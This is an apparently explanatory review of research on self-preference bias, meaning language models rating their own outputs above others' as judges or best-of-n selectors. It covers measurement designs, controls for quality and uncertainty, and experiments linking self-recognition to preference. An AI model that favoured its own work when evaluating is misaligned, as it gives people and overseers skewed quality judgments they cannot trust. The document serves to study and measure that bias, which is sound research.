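# Self-preference bias when language models rank their own sampled outputs

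## How a model ranks its own samples, and why bias is suspected

A developer can have a language model write several answers to a question and then have the same model choose the best one, without a human grader or an answer key. This can improve results without any retraining. But the model is judging its own work, and language models acting as judges often rate their own text above text of equal quality from other sources. Whether that tendency also distorts a choice among answers that all come from one model is a separate question.

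*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A mathematics competition question gives three equations in the positive numbers x, y and z and asks for the smallest possible value of their product. The equations have two solutions, with products 576 and 1/576, so the right answer is 1/576. In one run, the model received four of its own answers side by side, with instructions to compare them and rate each from 1 to 10. Three answers gave 576 and one gave 1/576. In its written reasoning, the model identified that the three wrong answers had mistakenly assumed that x, y and z all exceed 1, although the question only requires them to be positive. It rated each of those three 1 and the fourth 10.

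The same model was much worse at scoring answers one at a time. When Buvanesh and colleagues had it score one of the wrong answers alone 20 times, it gave the answer a 10 on 19 of them. When the same answer appeared in random groups of four, the model gave it a 1 or a 2 17 times out of 20. They picked this single problem to illustrate the benefit of scoring answers together, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. It does show that a model's score for its own answer can depend heavily on the form of the request.

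### Why one prompt yields different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. Each draw affects the probabilities for later tokens, so an early difference between two runs of the same prompt can lead to different wording, methods or results.

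Temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. As Real Python explains, the software divides the logits by the temperature before it converts them to probabilities. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If a model chooses between only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1. This rises to 88% at 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) gives an example in which one model suggests an unconventional name for a cat three times at each setting. At 0.2, all three replies were versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", two of them with the surname "von Purrington". At 0.7, one reply used "of the Midnight Snack" instead.

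At a temperature of 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run should be identical. But small rounding differences, which depend on how many requests a server is handling at once, can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0, which produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Developers who want varied answers set the temperature well above 0, where the interface lets them. Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to Real Python.

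The candidate pool is the set of answers that a model samples for one prompt and then chooses from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer. Buvanesh and colleagues report that on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agentic tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, compared with a single attempt. A user gets that gain only if something picks a successful attempt out of the five.

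### Three ways of asking

The simplest approach is to show the model one answer and ask for a score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses such a prompt, with a scale from 0 to 100 and four criteria: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The software repeats the request for each candidate and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call this pointwise scoring. It needs one call per candidate, or more if the developer averages several scores for each, but nothing ties the scores to a common standard. In the competition problem, the wrong answer averaged 9.95 out of 10 when scored alone, which left a right answer almost no room to score higher.

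In pairwise comparison, the model sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows from 120 for a pool of 16 answers to 8,128 for a pool of 128, so developers usually run only some of them. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, organised the comparisons as a tournament. Each answer first meets a minimum number of opponents. The algorithm then pairs answers with similar standings, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because comparing near-equals gives more information about the ranking than comparing mismatched answers. The model rates both answers in a pair from 1 to 10, and the win is weighted by the gap between the ratings, so a 9 against a 2 counts seven times as much as a 6 against a 5. For 16 answers, they allowed between 16 and 48 comparisons.

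The third option is to show the model the whole list in one prompt. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, numbered a model's sampled answers and had the model return the number of the best. This takes only one call, but long answers make the prompt long. The random groups of four in the opening example are a compromise between pairs and the full list. Buvanesh and colleagues split a pool of 128 answers into 32 groups, had the model rate the answers in each group in one call, repeated this with reshuffled groups, and averaged each answer's ratings.

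*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced universal self-consistency, a list prompt with a different question. The model sees all the answers, usually eight, and picks the one most consistent with the others. This extends majority voting to summaries and other free text, where no two answers match exactly, so a program cannot count votes.

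Studies disagree on how much the format matters. Jiang and colleagues also scored each answer separately, using models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and found little difference from the list prompt. Singh and colleagues, and later Buvanesh and colleagues, found a clear advantage to showing answers together, but they used newer models and tested mostly on hard mathematics and code. The disagreement may come from the models or the tasks. Either way, a result about bias under one format may not hold under another.

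### Judges, selectors and their possible biases

A judge is a model that scores or compares answers, whoever wrote them. Under the definition in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-4 is a judge whether it grades a summary by Llama 2 or one of its own. A selector has the narrower job of choosing one answer from a candidate pool. GPT-OSS-20B is a selector when it picks the best of four solutions.

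A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher, relative to output from other sources, than the quality warrants. For example, GPT-4 shows self-preference if it gives its own news summary a 5 and Llama 2's a 3 when human readers find the two equally good. The condition about quality matters because a strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) includes this condition when it introduces the term but drops it from its formal definition, which requires only that a model favour its own outputs over texts by other models and people. Interpreting a study of self-preference therefore depends on knowing which of the two it measured.

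Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by other sources at better than chance. For example, a model shows some self-recognition if it picks out its own summary in 70 of 100 pairs, since guessing would give about 50. Neither "self-recognition" nor "self-preference" implies that the model has a concept of itself. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same underlying model wrote the text and judged it, and they note that a model could prefer its own text without recognising it.

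Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given model, with lower values meaning more predictable text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For example, a text of three tokens to which the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as for a uniform choice among four tokens at each step. A model's own samples tend to have low perplexity under that model because sampling favors tokens to which it assigns high probability. A judge that prefers predictable text could therefore appear to have a self-preference bias.

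Order bias occurs when an answer's position changes the judge's verdict. For example, a judge might pick summary A when A comes first and summary B when B comes first. Panickssery and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and found that GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. To compensate, they averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders. Order bias may affect list prompts less. When Chen and colleagues shuffled their lists five times, accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed at 89.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. This is limited evidence, because the selector could pick different answers after each shuffle and still be right equally often. Order bias can also occur when one model wrote every answer.

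### One author or several

In a between-model comparison, Panickssery and colleagues compared a model's own answers with answers by other models or people. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two datasets, and had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise the same articles at temperature 0. Each model then judged its own summary against one from another source, without being told where the other came from. They measured how strongly the judge favoured its own text.

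In within-model selection, a model chooses only among its own answers. Jiang and colleagues had one model sample several answers at a temperature of 0.7, then choose among them at temperature 0. They compared the chosen answer's score with that of an answer drawn at random from the same pool. If the selector has any skill, its choices should score higher than the random draw. The design can reveal a poor selector, but it can't measure how often the model favours its own answers over those of others, because the pool contains no answers from others.

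Researchers who work on selection nevertheless cite the between-model findings as a reason for concern. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues when it lists judges' possible preference for their own generations as a difficulty of verification. Buvanesh and colleagues cite the same work and suggest that self-preference "plausibly" contributes to the errors that remain however often a model repeats its scoring. They did not measure self-preference separately, so they are inferring its role from the between-model findings. That inference needs an argument, because self-preference is defined by comparing a model's text with text from other sources. When every candidate is the model's own, it is unclear whether self-preference can still affect the ranking.

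Self-preference bias may cancel out when a model ranks its own samples. If the model adds the same bonus to the score of everything it wrote, every candidate receives that bonus and the ranking doesn't change.

The bias could also persist as a preference for the model's habitual style, meaning the wording, format and line of reasoning it produces most often. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that a model writes in a certain style because it treats that style as good. It would then favour its own outputs over another model's for their style, not because it wrote them. Samples from one model vary in how closely they follow its habits, so this preference could still favour some over others. The prompt affects how much style can influence the ranking. Buvanesh and colleagues instructed the model to grade only the final answer in their mathematics prompt,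 whereas a request to rate clarity leaves room for judging style.

The model may instead be repeating an error. Of the 128 answers that GPT-OSS-20B sampled for the competition problem, 67 gave the same wrong result and only 45 the right one, so a majority vote would have failed as well. A model that tends to assume x, y and z exceed 1 when it solves the problem may make the same assumption when it checks a solution, and so appear lenient towards its own work. One way to tell the difference is to have it score another model's solution that ends in 576. If it gives that solution a 10 just as readily, the fault lies in its mathematics and not in a preference for its own text.

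## How self-preference between models is measured, and how much survives controls

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over someone else's. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who wrote them. A ranking of eight answers contains seven comparisons between the judge's own answer and a rival, which gives a simple rate:

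own-answer win rate = comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer / all comparisons that include its own answer.

Claude Opus 5 had a raw self-preference rate of 99.4%, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a mid-tier model from Alibaba, had a rate of 18.8%. Both rates largely reflect the quality of the answers, since the eight judges together also ranked Opus's answers first and Qwen's last. Both models still ranked their own answers somewhat higher than the other judges did. The raw rate therefore exaggerates the bias of a model that writes good answers and hides the bias of one that writes poor answers.

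A fair judge would pick its own answers 50% of the time only if they were exactly as good as its rivals'. To correct the raw self-preference rate, researchers must estimate what a fair judge would have chosen. They have based that estimate on human votes, other models, answer keys, and how the judge treats text by others.

### Human votes as the standard

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two models' answers to the same request. They borrowed their formula from research on fairness in automated decisions. A hiring program meets the standard of "equal opportunity" if it accepts qualified men and qualified women at the same rate. For a judge, an answer counts as qualified if people preferred it, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

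bias = P(judge picks own | humans prefer own) − P(judge picks other | humans prefer other).

A value of 0 means no bias, and a negative value means that the judge undervalues its own answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 (0.945). They preferred the rival's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118 (0.425). The difference, 0.520, was the highest among the eight judges, all of which are now several generations old. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also showed considerable bias, while three open-weight models had negative values.

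The effect looks much smaller when the same counts are added together. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs (89.9%), and people picked it in 1,960 (87.6%), a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The large figure comes from the 278 pairs, an eighth of the total, in which people preferred the other answer.

Human votes are especially unreliable for those pairs. Suppose a model writes the better answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters mistakenly choose the worse answer in 10% of pairs. They then prefer the model's answer in 820 pairs and the rival's in 180, and half of those 180 votes are mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with the voters in 810 of the 820 pairs but in only 90 of the 180, so its bias score would be 0.988 − 0.500 = 0.488. GPT-4 may well have favoured its own text, but when one side wins most of the time, a modest amount of noise in the votes can produce a score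 almost as large as GPT-4's.

Differences in taste also count as bias under this formula. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, whereas GPT-4 first explained that it can't see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own, although both lists were good.

Judges that give scores rather than choose between two answers raise a further problem, because some are generous to everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated generosity from self-preference with a regression. In simplified form, their model of a judge's score is

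judge's score = a + b × human score + g (if the answer is the judge's own) + f (if a related model wrote it) + error.

Here a is the judge's general leniency, b is how closely it follows the human scores, g is its self-preference, and f is its preference for its own family of models. In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8 and g is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives a rival's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

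Three trained people scored each of 5,364 answers from nine models. The estimate of g was positive for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. Because human scores are a noisy measure of quality, the regression can attribute some of the real quality of a strong model's answers to g when the model judges itself. This may have contributed to the positive estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it is a less plausible explanation for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

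### Other models as the standard

Human scoring is expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced it with a "gold judgment", the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three was under test. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers.

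The DBG score comes from a standard model of pairwise choice. Let d be how much better the judge's answer is than the rival's, and let b be a bonus that the judge adds to its own. A fair judge picks its own answer with probability σ(d), and a biased judge does so with probability σ(d + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The DBG score is the average of σ(d + b) − σ(d).

Subtracting the gold judges' win rate can reverse the apparent direction of a model's bias. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The gold judges gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's figure only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it could have suggested mild self-preference.

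However, the same bonus can produce different DBG scores, depending on the quality gap between the two answers. A bonus of 0.5 raises the judge's win rate from 50% to 62% when the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when its own answer is far better (d = 3). A small DBG score may therefore reflect a small bias or a large quality gap.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the gold judgments with human verdicts on 100 pairs and found that they agreed on 74. The win rates for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct were still close, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. The gold judgments are therefore more reliable for estimating an average win rate than for judging a single answer.

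They also found much higher scores for small models. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had 2.1. They suggest that larger models assess quality more fairly. But a judge that can't tell the answers apart picks its own about half the time. If the gold judges prefer a tiny model's answer in only 8% of pairs, choosing at random would give that model a score of 42 points (50 minus 8). A high DBG score can therefore come from poor judging, without any self-preference.

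### Warranted and unwarranted self-preference

On questions with an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer itself. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on mathematics, factual questions and code. Every judge compared its answers with those of the same seven models. For the two measures below, they used only questions on which one of the two answers was right and the other wrong:

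warranted share = times the judge picks its own right answer / times it picks its own answer

unwarranted rate = times the judge picks its own wrong answer / times its own answer is wrong and the other is right.

The warranted share (the "legitimate self-preference ratio") and the unwarranted rate (the "harmful self-preference propensity") are each averaged over the seven rivals. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a warranted share of 96.57% and an unwarranted rate of 86%.

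Both figures can be high because they have different denominators. If the model is wrong on 10 of these questions, an unwarranted rate of 86% means it picks its own wrong answer about 9 times. For 96.57% of its votes for itself to be warranted, it must also pick its own right answer about 240 times. Most of its votes for itself are correct because it is seldom wrong on these questions, even though it usually picks its own answer when it is wrong.

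The warranted share is a weak measure of fairness. A judge that always picked its own answer, without reading either one, would have a warranted share equal to the proportion of these questions it had solved, so a strong solver would score highly. The unwarranted rate is more informative, because a fair and competent judge would keep it near zero. This rate tended to be higher for models that were better at the task, on both MATH500 and the factual questions.

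But the unwarranted rate covers only questions the judge got wrong. As in the competition problem, the judge may be repeating an error rather than favouring its own text. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare its verdicts on its own mistakes with its verdicts on another model's mistakes.

### Comparing the judge's own mistakes with those of others

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, made that comparison. They started with cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer. They then replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same reference, and asked the judge to vote again. The difference is the part of the vote that depends on whose mistake it is:

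surplus = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer).

For example, if a judge gives 60% of its vote to its own wrong solution and 55% to another model's wrong solution, the unwarranted rate is 60% but the surplus is only 5 points. When several other models also failed, the researchers averaged over them.

This baseline shows how uncertainty alone creates apparent bias. A judge that cannot tell which of two answers is right gives each half its vote. When its own answer is wrong, a perfect judge would give that answer nothing, so the guessing judge appears to have a bias of 50 points. It would also give half its vote to any other wrong answer, so its surplus would be zero. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with its DBG score of 41.7, is almost exactly this case. On the same benchmark and against the same rival, it gave 49.8% of its vote to its own inferior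 answers and 50.0% to other models' inferior answers, so guessing probably accounts for most of that DBG score.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this baseline, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups. They report that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. About half of the results remained statistically significant.

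The 89.6% figure matches an unweighted average of the percentage reductions in 50 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. The four missing combinations are those in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged news summaries, and including them would raise the average to 93.5%. In 16 of the 50, the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge favoured other models' losing answers over its own. These cases raise the average and offset others in which much of the bias remained. In absolute terms, the judges gave an average of 38.8% of their vote to their own losing answers and 34.0% to other models' losing answers, a difference of 4.8 percentage points.

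Judges differed widely around that average. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave 62.0% of its vote to its own wrong answers, and 19.3 points of this were surplus. Llama-3.2-3B gave 18.7% on the same questions, with a surplus of −12.6 points. On general instructions, 22.9 of Gemma-2-9B's 43.5 points were surplus. The larger Qwen models kept a positive surplus on most tasks, but some of these results rest on few examples. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus of 20.0 points on MATH500, for instance, is based on 20 examples.

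"Uncertainty" is also a narrower label than the comparison supports, because the baseline removes anything that leads a judge to accept other models' mistakes as readily as its own, including a confident misconception that several models share. As evidence for uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues point out that the judge's votes were about as close to 50–50 on other models' mistakes as on its own. Their matching ensures only that both answers lost to the reference, so one could still be closer to correct than the other. They repeated the analysis with other models' answers that contained the same error, and then with models of similar overall accuracy, and got consistent but less precise results.

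The evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference is weaker when measured against the baseline. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned step by step before the verdict, and less often still if they were models trained for long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning in ordinary models and found that it did not consistently reduce the surplus over the baseline. For Qwen models, the surplus tended to rise.

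### Three recent studies that disagree

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality before the judge saw the answers. They had 20 models answer 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers, deliberately weighted toward close cases, into groups of equal quality. Their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs.

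Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that contained its own answer, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted only the cases in which it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had it judge equal pairs by other models, with one answer in each pair designated as the target:

bias = P(picks own answer in both orders) − P(picks the target in both orders).

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest value, 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight judges had a positive bias, nine had a negative one and three were near zero. One of the three, Llama-3.2-3B, picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and picked the target equally rarely. The order of the answers decided nearly all its verdicts, so its score of zero isn't evidence that it judges fairly.

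Subtracting the baseline can't completely remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, though Yang and colleagues say it does remove them. Suppose a judge prefers bullet points and always uses them. In pairs of answers from other models, the target will have bullet points about as often as its opponent, so the preference averages out of the baseline. In pairs that include the judge's own answer, the preference consistently helps that answer. The positive and negative scores may therefore partly reflect whether each model writes in the style it prefers as a judge.

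Ansari and colleagues held the answer itself fixed and changed the judge. Their main measure compares the rank that a model gives its own answer with the ranks that the other seven judges give the same answer:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

A low rank is good, so a positive value means that the model ranks its own answer more favorably than the other models do. All eight judges had positive values, averaging 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The table shows four of the judges. Its two columns of average ranks are derived from the published win rates and biases.

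| Judge | Own-answer win rate | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from other judges | Answer rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate but only a third of the rank bias of GPT-5.6 Sol. Raw scores would also have been misleading. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, apparently because it scores other models' answers even more strictly.

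The bias was about the same when the judges received no grading criteria, at 1.26 places. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. In simulated patient consultations it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. However, the other judges are not an independent measure of clinical quality, and the researchers have not yet finished their comparison with physicians. When a model disagrees with the panel about its own answer, the panel may sometimes be wrong.

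Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no clear preference of this kind. He reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The same five models had written the descriptions. For each type of item, the results form a table with a row for every writer and a column for every judge, and Żatuchin fitted

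share of choices for the model's text = average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium + error.

The writer effect measures how much a model's descriptions appeal to all judges, and the judge effect measures how much a judge favors model-written text in general. The premium applies only when a model judges its own text. Across the three tables, it was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin reshuffled which judge counted as each writer's own model, and 17 of the 120 possible arrangements gave a premium at least as large, for a p-value of 0.14.

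Żatuchin's null result is strong evidence against a premium of 5 points or more in this setting, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points. According to his simulations, the test would have detected a 5-point premium 97% of the time and a 3.4-point premium 80% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all released by 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question bears on its business. His figures come from public data that others can check.

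He found a different result in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one model-written passage. The premium there was 14.8 points (p = 0.04). But a passage that a model writes to answer a question tends to contain the answer the model would give without it, so the experiment couldn't separate a preference for the model's own text from a preference for text that agrees with that answer.

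### What each design holds fixed

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things under the name "self-preference". Each holds some factors constant, varies others, and leaves the rest uncontrolled.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | What can still look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wataoka and colleagues | Human verdict | Whose answer people preferred | Mistaken votes, differences in taste |
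| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Pair of answers | Judge or gold panel | Guessing by a weak judge |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Judge, and losing to the reference | Who wrote the losing answer | One losing answer being better than the other |
| Yang and colleagues | Judge, and approximate quality | Whether its own answer is in the pair | A taste that the judge's own writing satisfies |
| Ansari and colleagues | Answer | Judge | A sound judgment that the panel doesn't share |
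| Żatuchin | Writer and judge averages | Whether writer and judge match | Agreement with the judge's own beliefs |

The choice of standard can change the sign of the measured bias. In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equal. If they rated Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers more highly than Claude did, its answers would be paired with rivals that Claude considered better, and it would appear to be biased against itself. The two Claude models in the medical study had positive biases, but they were newer versions, the task was different, and the standard was a panel of seven other judges.

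This can't explain why the medical study and Żatuchin's differ, because their calculations are nearly the same. In a complete table, Żatuchin's premium is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the others. Answer rank bias, averaged over the eight judges, is the same difference calculated on ranks, with the sign reversed because low ranks are better. Moving up 1.22 of seven places means winning about 17 percentage points more of the comparisons with rivals, while the premium in Żatuchin's data is 1.9 percentage points.

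The explanation must lie in the task or the models. The medical judges were 2026 models that ranked detailed answers by eight models against one another. Żatuchin's judges were older models, and each chose between a short description written by a model and one written by a person. Long answers leave more room for a recognisable way of writing or reasoning, and newer models may differ more in their preferences. No study has varied these factors separately, so either explanation is possible.

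It is also unclear how much of the preference is for a model's own text and how much is for text from its model family. In the medical study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimated the two effects separately and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured both their own answers and those of related models. Żatuchin found no family preference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only related pair in his data.

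Together, the controlled studies point to a smaller and less uniform bias than the raw win rates suggest. The bias is sometimes negative or too small to detect, but it remains substantial for some judges, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

All of these designs need text from a second source. The matched baseline requires another model's mistake, and the equal-quality test requires another model's answer of the same standard. The medical study holds the answer fixed, but it still works only because the list contains answers by other models. If all eight answers came from one model, their ranks would average 4.5 for every judge, so the average answer rank bias would be zero regardless of the model's preferences.

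## Whether knowing the author causes the preference

A judge may favour its own text because it recognises that text. This explanation requires the judge to detect who wrote an answer and that information to change its verdict. Researchers have found some evidence for each step, but mostly in separate experiments.

### Training judges to recognise themselves

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models prefer their own news summaries because they recognize them. The summaries were single sentences in the XSUM dataset and three or four short highlights in CNN/DailyMail. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 which summary was better and, separately, which one the model had written.

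The researchers asked both questions about pairs of summaries and about single ones. For a pair, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. If it gave "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.2, its confidence in summary 1 was 0.75. For a single summary, the model either answered yes or no when asked if it had written the summary, or rated it from 1 to 5. To compare the formats, the researchers divided the score for the model's own summary by the sum of the scores for both. A rating of 4 for its own and 3 for the other would give a self-preference of 0.57.

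When shown pairs of summaries, GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could only tell its summaries from human ones, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its summaries from GPT-4's. All three models recognised their own summaries most easily, and preferred them most strongly, when a person had written the other summary.

Models were worse at recognizing their own summaries when shown one text at a time. When asked whether they had written a summary, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave "yes" an average probability above 0.7 regardless of who had written it. GPT-4 nearly always answered no. It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.039 for its own summaries, 0.013 for human ones and 0.195 for Llama 2's, so it was more likely to identify Llama 2's summaries as its own than the ones it had written.

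To find out whether recognition drives preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Each training example showed two summaries of an article and the number of the one the model had written. After 500 examples, both models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The training examples contained no judgments of quality, yet self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition across the versions of each model. Training on one dataset had a similar effect on results for the other.

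Training can change a model in other ways, so the researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks. Some learned to compare summaries by length, vowel count or readability, and others learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. These versions fell on the same line, which suggests that the relation doesn't depend on one particular kind of training.

The preference could also cause the recognition. If training had improved the models' summaries, the models might have recognised their work by its quality, and preferring it would have been justified. To test this, the researchers had judges compare summaries by the trained versions with summaries by the original models. Excluding a few versions that had become useless and wrote only the characters "1" and "2", the average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even split, so better writing after training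 can't explain the result. But the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 identified its summaries in the first place because they were better than its rivals'.

Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal link, but not proof. They could not inspect the mechanism inside the models, and no set of control tasks can rule out every alternative explanation. Some apparent confounders may also be part of the mechanism. For example, if a model recognises its summaries by their length, training it to compare lengths should change both recognition and preference, and this would not count against a causal link. They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, which later studies added.

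Another explanation fits the straight line equally well. Both questions show the model the same pair of summaries and ask it to answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick one kind of summary may keep picking it when the question changes from authorship to quality. Recognition and preference would then rise together because the model gives the same answer to both questions. The control versions would fall on the line for the same reason.

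The link between recognition and preference was less consistent for individual pairs. The researchers measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when both rank the pairs in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, training with 500 examples raised tau from 0.41 to 0.74. For Llama 2, it fell from 0.73 to 0.58. Panickssery and colleagues limit their causal claim to a model's general ability to recognise itself. They don't claim to have shown that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary as its own, which is what would matter when choosing among several answers.

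### Calling the best answer one's own

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using a test modelled on the security questions that companies use to identify customers. Ten models each wrote questions meant to reveal which model had answered them. One question asked for an entity of any kind with three unique attributes or powers. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

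Some models beat chance at identifying their own answers, but others fell well below it. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would be near 50%, so GPT-3.5 evidently could tell them apart but usually attributed Opus's answer to itself. Across the ten models, weaker models tended to choose stronger models' answers. The pattern was broadly the same when the question was which answer each model preferred instead of which it had written.

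This suggests another explanation for the news summary results. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models that Panickssery and colleagues tested, so it could have reached 73.5% by identifying the better summary as its own. Choosing this way would also explain why Llama 2 failed to recognise its own summaries against those of either GPT model. In that case, the models judge quality first and infer authorship from it, so recognition doesn't cause the preference.

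Davidson and colleagues found that some models recognized their own answers to particular questions with over 90% accuracy. Those answers often contained a distinctive opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. However, no more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any single question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

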